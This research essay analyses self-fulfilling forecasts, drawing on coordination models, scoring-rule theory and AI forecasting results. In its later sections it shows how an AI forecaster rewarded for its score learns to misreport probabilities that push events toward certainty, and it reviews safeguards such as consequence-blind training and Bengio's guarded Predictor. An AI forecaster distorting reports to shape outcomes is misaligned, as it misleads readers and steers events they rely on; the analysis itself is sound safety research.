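The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Metaculus avoids this problem by giving both sides the same questions. Its latest results, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), show that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from significant. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 they still took the top four individual places, but only six of the top ten, compared with nine the season before.

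AI systems also do well in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament. De Neufville works with one of the companies involved, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

However, an AI that matches superforecasters may not add much to what the public already knows. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters reliably beat that price after correcting for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so the problem isn't specific to AI. If an AI forecast mostly repeats the market price, people who already follow the market have little reason to change their behaviour in response.

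These tests also don't measure how well a forecaster can predict the effect of announcing each possible value, which an influential forecaster must do to find a self-consistent forecast. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that its skill on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") is much less certain. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

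Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what, because two things can move together without one influencing the other. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. A similar test could measure whether an AI system can predict the effects of its own forecasts.

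### Many users do not always mean much influence

The number of people who use a forecast is a poor guide to its uptake w. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a hurricane forecast may lead huge numbers of people to evacuate but doesn't change the storm's path, so w for the path is zero. The forecast can still affect other outcomes, such as the number of deaths, so a forecaster has to measure influence separately for each outcome.

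A forecast can strongly influence its outcome even when it has only one user. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, imagines someone asking an AI system whether to marry their partner and being told that, if they do, there is an 85 percent chance of divorce within five years. Almost nobody else would see the answer, but the couple's behaviour largely determines whether they divorce.

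According to the same post, good forecasts have become much easier to get. Hiring human superforecasters could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so only a few institutions did it, for a few important questions. An AI forecast of whether colds would become half as common by 2040 took five minutes and cost eight dollars. Many more people will probably use forecasts as a result, but if each asks about something different, few may act on a forecast of any one event.

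There is less evidence that people act on the answers. Beyond gambling, forecasting of this kind is still niche and has little connection to most decisions, according to *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*. One reason it gives is that organisations want to know what to do, while forecasts usually cover only what will happen. Alexander also finds it hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously.

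Even enthusiasts may ignore a forecast they dislike. The Astral Codex Ten post reports that two AI systems, when asked, gave a 1 percent and a 2.2 percent chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. The writer, whose own movement was putting much of its money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the systems' expertise. If the movement had believed the forecasts and given up, the treaty might have become even less likely. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that a system with an excellent record can still have almost no influence over people who have a strong reason to disagree.

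Traders rely on AI forecasts more directly. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Bets on an election move the market price, but they change votes only if voters or campaigns react to that price. In a share market, the price is the outcome traders are predicting, so even a few traders with enough money can influence it considerably.

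A small audience can also matter if it controls a decision. Alexander expects that people who work on AI safety would be easy to persuade to use AI forecasts in policy and funding decisions. If a project depended on money from fewer than ten funders, and they all consulted the same system about whether it would succeed, uptake could be close to 1.

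## When greater trust in public information produces several equilibria

Uptake measures how many people act on a forecast, but not how strongly they react. In one economic model, the strength of the reaction depends on how much people want to conform and how much their tastes differ. In another, it depends on how accurate people's private information is compared with public information.

### Conformity and differences in taste

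Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, study people who make a yes-or-no choice and prefer to do what others do. Suppose workers are deciding whether to join a strike. If joining counts as 1 and staying at work as −1, the average choice m is 1 when everyone joins, 0 when half do and −1 when nobody does. For each worker, joining is better than staying at work by

2h + 2Jm + a personal term

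Here h is the average private preference for joining and J is the strength of the wish to conform. The personal term varies between workers along a bell-shaped (logistic) curve, and β is high when it varies little. The share of workers who gain from joining is 1/(1 + e^(−2β(h + Jm))). Doubling this share and subtracting 1 gives the average choice. If workers expect an average choice of m and are right, then

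m = tanh(β(h + Jm))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, with a slope of 1 at its steepest point. Each solution is a self-consistent forecast of turnout, provided every worker believes the newspaper that announces it.

The right-hand side has a slope of at most βJ. If people want to conform and βJ is below 1, the right-hand side is therefore a contraction, so there is only one solution. There is still only one when βJ equals 1, because the slope reaches 1 at a single point.

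When βJ is 1.5, the number of solutions depends on h. It changes where the graph touches the diagonal with a slope of exactly 1. The slope at a solution is 1.5(1 − m²), which equals 1 when m is about ±0.577. Inverting tanh at m = 0.577 gives

βh = 0.658 − 1.5 × 0.577 ≈ −0.21

and m = −0.577 gives 0.21. There are three solutions only if βh is between these values. With h = 0, turnouts of 7, 50 and 93 percent are all self-consistent. With βh = 0.1, they are 10, 40 and 95 percent, and with βh = 0.3, only 97 percent is.

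These limits are easier to interpret as the turnout we would see if workers had the same private tastes but no wish to conform.

| βJ | Largest βh, in absolute value, with three solutions | Turnout without conformity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 49 to 51% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 40 to 60% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 26 to 74% |
| 3 | 1.30 | 7 to 93% |

Just above the threshold, several turnouts are self-consistent only if private opinion is almost evenly divided. When βJ is 3, almost nobody might join the strike even if 90 percent of the workforce privately favour it.

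### Why variety helps

When people's tastes vary more, a single solution is more likely because fewer people are close to changing their minds at the same time. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (Gallo, 2009) gives the variance of the random taste for each option, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.81/β for the personal term. Doubling the spread of tastes therefore halves β. If βJ was 1.5, it falls to 0.75, and only one turnout is self-consistent for any h.

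*Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (Gordon, Nadal and colleagues, 2007) extends this to other distributions of tastes. For a single-peaked distribution of a given shape, there can be several equilibria only if the ratio of social influence to the standard deviation of tastes exceeds a critical value, which depends on the shape.

The slope depends on how many people are close to indifferent. Volpe shows that, in the special case where the average private preference is zero and the distribution of tastes has a single peak, there is only one equilibrium if the total influence on each person is below 1/f(0). Here f(0) is the density of people who are privately indifferent, and total influence is the change in a person's payoff from choosing yes as expected turnout rises from 0 to 100 percent.

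Suppose half the workers have tastes clustered around indifference with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other half have a standard deviation of 2. The limit on influence is then about 0.48. If all the workers' tastes instead followed a single normal distribution with the same overall standard deviation, the limit would be about 3.5. A few people with extreme opinions therefore do little to prevent several equilibria if many others are nearly indifferent.

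### Partial trust in a forecast

So far, the workers have fully believed the newspaper. Suppose instead that they give its forecast p a weight of t and a fixed prior expectation m₀ a weight of 1 − t, with both on the scale from −1 to 1. The response map is then

f(p) = tanh(β(h + J(tp + (1 − t)m₀)))

Its slope is at most βJt, so only one forecast is accurate if βJt is below 1. With βJ = 1.5, this condition holds when t is below two thirds. The uptake model gives the same limit on w, although here everyone partly follows the forecast.

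Above the limit, the number of accurate forecasts also depends on workers' prior expectation of how many of them will join. If h is zero and that expectation is 50 percent, forecasts of 17, 50 and 83 percent are all accurate at t = 0.8. If it is instead 75 percent, only a forecast of about 90 percent is accurate at that level of trust, and others appear only when t reaches about 0.87. A shared prior expectation that clearly favours one outcome can therefore keep the accurate forecast unique at higher levels of trust.

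### Are real groups above the threshold?

Some evidence suggests that conformity can be strong enough to produce several equilibria. In *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, Bisin, Moro and Topa estimated a model of smoking among teenagers. They found strong influence within schools and among friends, and the estimated model often had several equilibria. This second finding depends on their model, because the data record only the behaviour that occurred in each school.

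Shared circumstances can also make people in a group behave alike, which can look like conformity. If a whole class does well, the pupils may have influenced one another, or they may have had a good teacher. Volpe removes such shared effects by comparing different types of people in the same group. In data from Tennessee primary schools, boys and girls conformed much more to classmates of their own gender. In Kenya, pupils deciding whether to take deworming treatment also conformed more to similar pupils, especially at younger ages.

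However, without further assumptions this method reveals only differences between influences, such as how much greater boys' influence is on other boys than on girls. Uniqueness depends on the size of the influences themselves, so these differences can't show whether a school is above the threshold. Gallo tried to estimate social influence from Italian data on marriage, divorce and suicidal tendencies, but found the results inconclusive.

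Other choices seem to involve little conformity. Gallo reproduces a comparison from the economist Daniel McFadden, whose model of commuting in San Francisco ignored social influence. Before a new rail system opened, the model predicted that 6.3 percent of commuters would use it, and 6.2 percent did. This suggests that a forecaster could safely ignore social influence in this case, though one good prediction doesn't prove that the influence was weak.

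### Attacking a currency

The other model concerns what people know. In 1998 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied speculators who decide whether to attack a currency that a central bank is trying to hold at a fixed exchange rate. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) uses a simple version. The strength of the currency, θ, is the share of speculators who must attack to bring it down. Attacking costs c, which is between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if the currency falls.

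If everyone knows θ exactly, and it is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria. In one, all the speculators expect an attack, so they all join in and the currency falls. In the other, none of them expects one, so nobody attacks and the currency survives.

Now suppose that each speculator's only information is a private estimate of θ, with an independent error. Those with estimates below some cut-off attack. A speculator exactly at the cut-off has no idea whether their estimate is high or low compared with the others', so to them the share attacking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the currency falls whenever its strength is below θ*, this speculator sees a probability of 1 − θ* that it will fall. They are indifferent between attacking and not, so this probability must equal the cost c. The only possible value of θ* is therefore 1 − c. With a cost of 0.4, the currency falls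 if its strength is below 0.6 and survives if it is above.

This result holds however small the private errors are, as long as there are some. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) argue that many models have several equilibria only because economists assume, for simplicity, that everyone knows the underlying conditions and what everyone else will do.

### Public and private accuracy

A public estimate z, such as a report on the central bank's reserves, changes this result because speculators know that others have seen it too. Let σx be the standard deviation of the private errors and σz that of the public error. In equilibrium, speculators attack if their private estimate is below some cut-off x*, which depends on z. The currency is just strong enough to survive when its strength equals the share attacking:

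θ* = Φ((x* − θ*)/σx)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A speculator at the cut-off must also be indifferent, so given x* and z, the probability that θ is below θ* must equal c. Combining the two conditions to eliminate x* gives

θ* = Φ((σx/σz²)(θ* − z) + k)

where k depends on the cost and the two errors, but not on θ* or z. This is again a fixed-point equation. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so the right-hand side has a slope of at most σx/(σz²√(2π)). There is exactly one equilibrium of this kind for every possible report if and only if

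σx ≤ √(2π) σz²

Morris and Shin found this condition, and Angeletos and Werning note that it also rules out every other kind of equilibrium. Halving the public error from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the largest private error the condition allows to a quarter, from about 0.63 to 0.16.

| Public error | Largest private error with one equilibrium | Weight on the public report at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 61% |
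| 0.25 | 0.16 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 1.5% |

The last column shows how much weight speculators give the public report when they estimate θ. If the public error is 0.1, a weight of just over 6 percent can be enough for several equilibria. This is because accurate private estimates, which lower the weight on the report, also make speculators' estimates very similar, so a small shared shift can move most of them across the cut-off. A researcher who asked speculators how much they relied on the report could easily conclude, wrongly, that it hardly mattered.

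Suppose the cost is 0.5, both errors are 0.25, and the report puts the currency's strength at 0.5. The critical strength θ* can then be 0.03, 0.5 or 0.97, so almost any currency with a strength between 0 and 1 could either fall or survive. If the private error falls to 0.15, the only possible value of θ* is 0.5. As with the strike, the number of equilibria also depends on the report's value. With both errors at 0.25, there are several equilibria only if the report is between about 0.41 and 0.59.

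Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, shows that as both kinds of information become increasingly accurate, the equilibria approach those of the case where everyone knows θ if the variance of the public error shrinks more than half as fast as that of the private errors. For example, if the two errors stay equal as they shrink, the currency model has a single equilibrium for every report only while both are at least 0.40.

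The constant √(2π) is specific to this model. Morris and Shin study investors whose payoff rises steadily with the share of others who invest, instead of jumping when a currency falls. In their model, public errors of 0.5 and 0.25 allow private errors of up to about 0.72 and 0.20. They also show that, for more general payoffs, one equilibrium is guaranteed if

σx < √(2π) σz² × ε/K

where K is the largest effect of other people's choices on the payoff and ε is the smallest effect of underlying conditions. The more people's payoffs depend on one another, the more accurate their private information must be.

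### Overreaction before the threshold

Public information can have a large effect even when there is only one equilibrium. In the investment model, Morris and Shin calculate how much an investor's private estimate must rise to offset a fall in the public estimate. The table shows the rise that offsets a one-point fall for an undecided investor when the public estimate and the public error are both 0.5.

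| Private error | If only the investor's own estimate of conditions mattered | With the effect of other investors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 points | 0.51 points |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 4.7 points |
| 0.7 | 1.96 points | 85 points |

Bad public news makes investors more pessimistic both about conditions and about whether others will invest. The second effect grows without limit as the private error approaches 0.72, just as small changes in the baseline had ever larger effects on the accurate forecast as L approached 1.

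As evidence for this effect, Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's work on advertising during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Advertisers pay more per viewer for very large audiences, and Chwe found that this premium was paid by sellers of products people prefer to buy when others do, such as a computer that needs compatible software, but not by sellers of batteries. Chwe had to judge which products were of this kind, so the evidence is indirect.

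People may also be unsure how accurate the public information is. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) distinguishes this uncertainty from knowing that the information is poor. Uncertainty about quality makes more people choose an action with a guaranteed payoff, and in some cases this leaves only one equilibrium where information known to be poor would allow several. But the single equilibrium may be a bad one. In the paper's applications, more uncertainty about the quality of news triggers a crisis when lenders decide whether to renew a loan, but less uncertainty triggers a currency crisis. A plausible reason is that lenders are safe if they withdraw, while speculators are safe if they don't attack.

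### Public information that comes from private information

So far, better private information has favoured a single equilibrium because the error in public information stayed the same. Angeletos and Werning point out that public information often comes from what individuals know, so it improves when private information does.

Their simplest example is a talk show on which N randomly chosen people reveal their private estimates. The average of these estimates has an error of σx/√N. Substituting this into the condition for one equilibrium gives

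N ≤ √(2π) σx

If the private error is 0.5, there is only one equilibrium when the talk show has one guest, but several are possible when it has two. If the private error falls to 0.1, several are possible even with one guest. Had the public information come from a separate report whose error stayed at 0.5, the equilibrium would have remained unique as the private error fell. A newspaper that polls depositors before writing about their bank could have the same effect as the talk show.

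A market price can pool information too. In Angeletos and Werning's main model, speculators first trade an asset whose value depends on θ. Those with more accurate estimates trade more aggressively, so the price reflects θ more closely. The price's error is

risk aversion × random variation in supply × σx²

so halving the private error cuts the price's error to a quarter. This is fast enough to produce several equilibria whenever private information is accurate enough. If risk aversion and the variation in supply are both 1, it happens once the private error is below about 0.74.

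This result depends on how the market works. If the asset's value also varies for reasons unrelated to θ, traders stay cautious however good their estimates are, and the price's error can't fall below a certain level. There may then be several equilibria when private information is moderately accurate, but only one when it is extremely accurate.

### From reports on conditions to forecasts of the outcome

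People's reactions to a forecast of whether a currency will fall can make the forecast wrong. A report on the central bank's reserves doesn't have this problem, because the reserves are the same whether or not speculators attack. A forecaster therefore can't use the condition σx ≤ √(2π)σz² to determine whether the response map has one accurate value.

When the currency model has several equilibria, the same report on reserves can lead to either an attack or calm, whereas each announced forecast leads to only one probability of the event.

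Angeletos and Werning have another version that is closer to a forecast, in which speculators see a noisy public report of the attack itself. They compare it to news coverage of a bank run, which may lead other depositors to withdraw. Each possible report leads to only one pattern of behaviour, but the same conditions and the same random error can be consistent with three different reports. If σ is the error in the report, on a scale that stretches out shares near 0 and 1, there are several equilibria when

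σ² × σx < 1/√(2π)

There can be several equilibria even when the report is quite inaccurate. With σ = 0.5, when half the speculators attack, the reported share is typically between about 31 and 69 percent. There are still several equilibria if the private error is below about 1.6, which is larger than the whole range of strengths at which the attack's size matters.

Taken literally, this version assumes that speculators respond to a report of what they are doing at that moment. Angeletos and Werning found similar results when some speculators act early and the rest see a noisy report of those early moves. That report still describes past actions, whereas a forecaster can choose what to announce before anyone acts.

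If speculators fully believe a forecast of the outcome, their private estimates no longer affect their decisions. Suppose the currency's strength is 0.6 and attacking costs 0.5. If a trusted forecaster announces that the currency will certainly fall, every speculator attacks and it falls. If the forecaster announces that it will certainly survive, nobody attacks and it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, even if every speculator's estimate of the currency's strength is almost perfect. Private information can therefore keep the accurate forecast unique only if people continue to weigh that information against the forecast.

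## What a predictor reports when only one forecast is accurate

Even when only one forecast is accurate, a forecaster can sometimes get a better score by reporting a different one, as in the earlier example of the biased coin. A proper scoring rule gives the highest score, on average, for reporting one's true belief, but only if the report can't affect the outcome.

Take a penalty equal to the squared error. If a forecaster announces p and the true probability is then f(p), the expected penalty is

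(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term is the square of the miss. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. An accurate forecast removes only the first term. Squaring makes that term very small when the miss is small, so a predictor scores better by missing slightly if doing so moves the true probability towards 0 or 1.

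### The best report when the response is a straight line

Suppose the response map is a straight line with slope a, so that f(p) = p* + a(p − p*). If a is below 1, p* is the only accurate forecast. The expected penalty changes with the report at a rate of

2(p − f(p)) − a(2p − 1)

Setting this to zero gives p − f(p) = a(p − 0.5). Since the miss p − f(p) is also (1 − a)(p − p*), the best report is

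p = p* + a(p* − 0.5)/(1 − 2a)

This holds if a is below 1/2 and the result lies between 0 and 1. If a is below 1/2 but the result is outside that range, the best report is the nearer end of the range.

For example, suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a strike will go ahead. The accurate forecast is 0.70, and each three-point rise in the forecast makes the strike one point more likely, so a is 1/3. The best report is then 0.90, which makes the true probability 0.77. The 13-point error adds 0.018 to the expected penalty, but the strike is now easier to predict, which lowers the penalty by 0.031. The expected penalty therefore falls from 0.210 to 0.197.

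| Slope | Best report | True probability | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The report misses by the most at a slope of 0.375, where the best report first reaches 1. At steeper slopes the report stays at 1, and its stronger influence brings the outcome closer to it. At a slope of 0.9, strikes follow 97 percent of the forecasts that call them certain, so the newspaper looks almost perfectly accurate even though its forecast is 30 points above the accurate one.

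When the outcome moves against the forecast, the best report is closer to 0.5 than the accurate one. In the road example, where the slope is −0.5 and the accurate forecast is 0.6, the best report is 0.575, which raises the true risk of a jam to about 0.61. The distortion is smaller than when the outcome moves with the forecast. A straight line that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 can't have a slope below −1, so the report moves at most a third of the way from p* to 0.5.

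### Why certainty becomes the best report at one half

The expected penalty, plotted against the report, has a curvature of 2 − 4a. When the slope a is below 1/2, the plot is a bowl with a single lowest point. When a is 1/2 it is a straight line, and when a is above 1/2 it is a dome, so in those two cases the lowest penalty is at one of the ends. The expected penalty is (1 − a)(1 − p*) for reporting 1 and (1 − a)p* for reporting 0, so the best report is then 1 if the accurate forecast p* is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below.

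If the accurate forecast is 0.5, no single report is best. All reports tie at a slope of 1/2, while at higher slopes 0 and 1 tie and both beat 0.5.

The petrol forecast has a slope of exactly 1/2 and an accurate value of 0.4. A newspaper that wanted the best score would announce that a shortage was impossible, and shortages would then occur on a fifth of holiday weekends. Its expected penalty would be 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the accurate forecast. There would be fewer shortages than with the accurate forecast, but only because the lowest expected penalty happened to be at the lower end of the scale. If the accurate forecast had been 0.6, the newspaper would have announced that a shortage was certain and caused more shortages than the accurate forecast would have.

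Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) found the same threshold for retrained models in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. They study the performative risk, a model's average loss on the data that results from using it. Retraining is guaranteed to approach a single stable point if the sensitivity of the data, ε, is below γ/β, a ratio that depends on the shape of the loss. They prove that the performative risk is convex, or bowl-shaped, if ε is at most half that ratio, γ/(2β).

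Their proof also requires, roughly, that a model between two others not produce data with a higher average loss than a mixture of those two models' data. Yes-or-no events with a straight-line response meet this condition. With squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the threshold is 1/2. When the slope is positive, their lower limit on the curvature, γ − 2εβ, is 2 − 4a, which equals the curvature above.

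Between the two thresholds, retraining can lead to the report with the worst score. If the accurate forecast is 0.5 and the slope is 0.75, retraining moves the report toward 0.5, which has an expected penalty of 0.25. Every other report has a lower expected penalty, and for reports of 0 or 1 it is only 0.125. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the only stable model has the highest possible performative risk, and its disadvantage grows without limit as the range of allowed parameters widens.

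They conclude that developers should minimise the performative risk directly instead of settling for a stable model. That makes sense when the loss is a real cost, such as money a bank loses on bad loans. It is poor advice for a public probability, because readers need to know how likely the event is, and the score exists only to get the forecaster to tell them.

The incentive to distort also depends on what the forecast is about. Miller and colleagues describe forecasts of the winning margin in an election, where predicting a large margin may discourage people from voting. Suppose a forecast of m makes the average margin f(m) but doesn't change the random variation around it. The expected squared error is then (m − f(m))² plus a constant, so the accurate forecast has the best score however strong the influence is. A yes-or-no event is different because changing its probability also changes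 how unpredictable it is.

### Other scoring rules and their limits

No proper scoring rule removes the problem completely. A rule is strictly proper if the forecaster's true belief is the only report with the best expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. For any such rule and any p* strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response map with L below 1 whose only accurate forecast is p*, but where another report scores better. The map's slope is just below 1, so every forecast is almost accurate. The forecaster can then choose whichever report would score best if it were accurate, and the small error barely lowers the score. They also prove that if a smooth response map is drawn at random from a sufficiently varied distribution, the best report is almost never accurate unless it lies at the edge of the range.

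To see what determines the size of the miss, let G(p) be the expected score from an accurate forecast of p. For a yes-or-no event, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p)

The slope G′ is the gain from being accurate about a more predictable event, and the curvature G″ determines how much a small misreport lowers the expected score. For squared error, the ratio G′/G″ is p − 0.5, which gives the earlier formula.

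With squared error, the miss is at most L|p − 0.5|, so it never exceeds L/2. If L is below 1, the error bound implies that the best report is within L/(2(1 − L)) of the accurate forecast. For L = 1/3, these limits are 0.17 and 0.25. An accurate forecast of 0.75 reaches both, because the best report is then 1 and the true probability becomes 0.83. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated straight-line responses and found that, at every slope from 0 to 1/2, some accurate forecast reached the limits.

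The logarithmic score, which developers also use to train language models on text, distorts the report less in the strike example. The best report is about 0.81 and the true probability is 0.74. A forecaster scored this way never reports certainty unless the report would make the event certain, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite.

For a yes-or-no event, the designer can make the gap between the best report and the true probability as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule in which G′(p) is e^(Kp), so the ratio G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere. With K = 100, the best report in the strike example is 0.705 and the true probability is 0.702.

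But this rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. With K = 100, the same small misreport lowers the expected score about 17 million times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2. An AI system trained with this rule might become very precise near 2/3 while learning almost nothing about events with probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this drawback, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the allowed error shrinks.

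With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule, even an impractical one, can make the error arbitrarily small if the designer knows only L. When influence is weak, the remaining error is at least proportional to L. The exponential method fails because the rule now has to penalize misreports in every direction. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and the contour lines of G would all have to bend as tightly as very small circles. They would be tiny loops around G's lowest point or short arcs near the edges, which can't cover the whole triangle.

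This result still holds if one forecaster answers a separate yes-or-no question about each of three candidates and the three probabilities must add up to 1. The sum of the three scores is then a proper scoring rule for three outcomes.

To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response maps with five outcomes and calculated the best report for each under the quadratic score. They stopped 52 runs that took more than two minutes, which left 948.

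| Euclidean distance from the best report | Mean | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the true probabilities it produces | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| To the accurate forecast | 0.152 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

A forecaster who overstated one outcome by seven percentage points and understated another by seven would miss by a distance of about 0.1. The size of the miss correlated with the strength of the influence at only 0.31. The position of the accurate forecast had a larger but less consistent effect. These results suggest that the strike example isn't unusual, though we can't learn from random maps how real audiences behave.

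### Training that takes the outcome as given

These distortions arise only if the forecaster accounts for its own influence when choosing a report. The usual way of training a model does not account for this influence. After each event, the training algorithm moves the report p in proportion to y − p, where y is the outcome, 1 or 0. It treats y as fixed data, even if the report helped cause it. The average adjustment is proportional to f(p) − p, which is zero only when the forecast is accurate.

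In the strike example, when a model reports 0.90, strikes happen 77 percent of the time, so training lowers the report. The average adjustment is zero only at 0.70. An algorithm that minimises the expected penalty would also account for how the report affects the outcome. At 0.90, this effect exactly offsets the benefit of correcting the error, so the algorithm would leave the report there.

Oesterheld and colleagues also use a game to describe the difference. One player, the forecaster, chooses the forecast, and the other tries to match the probability that the forecast produces. If they choose simultaneously, the forecaster takes the other player's choice as given, and every equilibrium is a self-consistent forecast. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the reply, the result is the score-maximising report.

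A forecaster can also learn to be accurate by minimising regret, depending on what its score is compared with. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the comparison is with the score of someone who knows the true probability resulting from the forecaster's report, then under mild conditions average regret approaches zero exactly when the forecaster's average error does. If the comparison instead uses the outcomes that each alternative report would have caused, low regret leads to the score-maximising report, whether or not it is accurate.

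Developers can easily bring the incentive back. A reinforcement learning method that tries different reports and repeats those that scored well will find the score-maximising report, because the scores include the report's effect on the outcome. Choosing between training methods by their total score has a similar effect. A developer who trained ten models correctly and kept the one with the best record after deployment would favour any model that had made events more predictable.

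Even a correct training method doesn't determine how a model behaves in new situations. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes, two of Oesterheld's co-authors writing under their first names, consider a predictor trained only on historical data, where its predictions affected none of the outcomes. A "consequence-blind" predictor, which ignores the effects of its own reports, would fit this data just as well as a "consequence-aware" one, which might use those effects. Rubi and Johannes think a fully consequence-blind predictor is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely.

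One existing proposal is to hide a small random share of the predictions until the events are over, and train the model only on those. The model then learns to predict as if nobody will read its answer, which gives the baseline. But this can fail when there are several predictors. If OpenAI and DeepMind each ask such a system about semiconductor prices, each system's forecast leaves out its own effect but includes the effect of the other's. According to Rubi and Johannes, the only equilibrium predictions are then self-consistent, so the feedback returns even though each company tried to remove it.

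### A unique report that is still wrong

When several forecasts are accurate, a developer might try to leave only one stable report by regularisation, which adds a penalty for straying from some target value. Suppose the developer trains the bank-run forecaster with squared error plus 0.3 times the squared distance of the report from 0.5. Given a true probability of f(p), the best fit is

(f(p) + 0.3 × 0.5)/1.3

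Dividing by 1.3 reduces the steepest slope from 1.245 in the bank's response map to about 0.96 in the retraining map. Because this is below 1, there is exactly one stable report by Banach's theorem, and retraining approaches it. That report is 0.32, but the true probability of a run is 0.27 when the predictor reports it. The three accurate forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, are no longer stable.

The stable report differs from the true probability by the weight of the penalty times the distance from the report to the target, which here is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.32), or about five percentage points. A smaller weight reduces this error but may allow several stable reports again. In this example, a weight of 0.1 still leaves only one stable report, 0.17, with a true probability of 0.14, although the slope test no longer guarantees that there is only one.

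The error would disappear if the target were an accurate forecast. With the same weight of 0.3, a target of 0.1 makes 0.1 the only stable report, and a target of 0.9 makes 0.9 the only one. Both reports are accurate, but the developer's choice of target then determines how many banks fail. With regularisation, the developer makes this choice in a training setting, where readers are unlikely to look for it.

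The penalty towards 0.5 also makes forecasts that have no influence less accurate. If the chance of rain is 0.9 whatever the forecaster says, the penalty leads the forecaster to report 0.81. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regularised scores because they are no longer proper, even when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

### Leaving the selection to code that people can inspect

In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data and is meant to give the probabilities that Bayes' rule implies, while separate code selects what to publish. The ban on rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its forecasts also bars developers from choosing between versions by how well they performed after deployment, which rules out the mistake with the ten models above. Developers who later record the effects of published forecasts may use those records only as ordinary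 data in a new training run.

The Predictor supplies the response map by estimating what would happen if the system published a particular forecast, and the surrounding code uses those estimates to find the accurate forecast. In the petrol example, the code could query the probability of a shortage if the system announces 0.3. The Predictor should return 0.35, so 0.3 is not self-consistent. The code then tries other values until it finds 0.4, for which the Predictor also returns 0.4.

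Even when only one forecast is accurate, the system must still determine whether to publish it. Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail that compares the risk of some specified harm with and without the announcement. It measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the harm happens and the probability that it doesn't. Announcing 0.4 raises the risk of a shortage from 0.2 to 0.4, an increase of about 0.98 in log-odds. If the designers counted a shortage as a harm and limited the increase to 0.5, the system would withhold its only accurate forecast.

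The paper argues that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Its bound multiplies the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss by the most that training can increase such a share. The paper gives reasons to expect both quantities to be small, but acknowledges that nobody can calculate either directly in practice. It sets out requirements for a system and does not test one.

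The separation is still a clear improvement on rewarding a forecaster for its final score, because people can inspect the rule that selects a forecast, and the Predictor gains nothing in training from making events predictable. But the published forecast is only as good as the Predictor's answers about announcements nobody has made. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the training data include small artificial cases where predictions affect outcomes. It is uncertain whether a model could generalise from those cases to a bank run.

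### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig proposes that the system answer with a set of probabilities. Readers may act on the whole set or on any part of it, including the empty set, which Heitzig treats as no answer. Each possibility leads to some true probability of the event, and the system should report the smallest set that consists of exactly these probabilities.

Such a set always exists because enlarging the answer can only add to the probabilities that might follow, and the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that rules of this kind have a smallest solution. The set always contains the baseline, since that is what happens without an answer.

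Heitzig recommends intervals for simple questions about probabilities, partly because an unrestricted set can have gaps. Suppose the true probability changes continuously with the forecast and never falls as the forecast rises, and announcing an interval never leads to a probability outside the range that its individual values would produce. The answer is then the interval between the baseline and the accurate forecast that repeated revision would reach, starting from the baseline.

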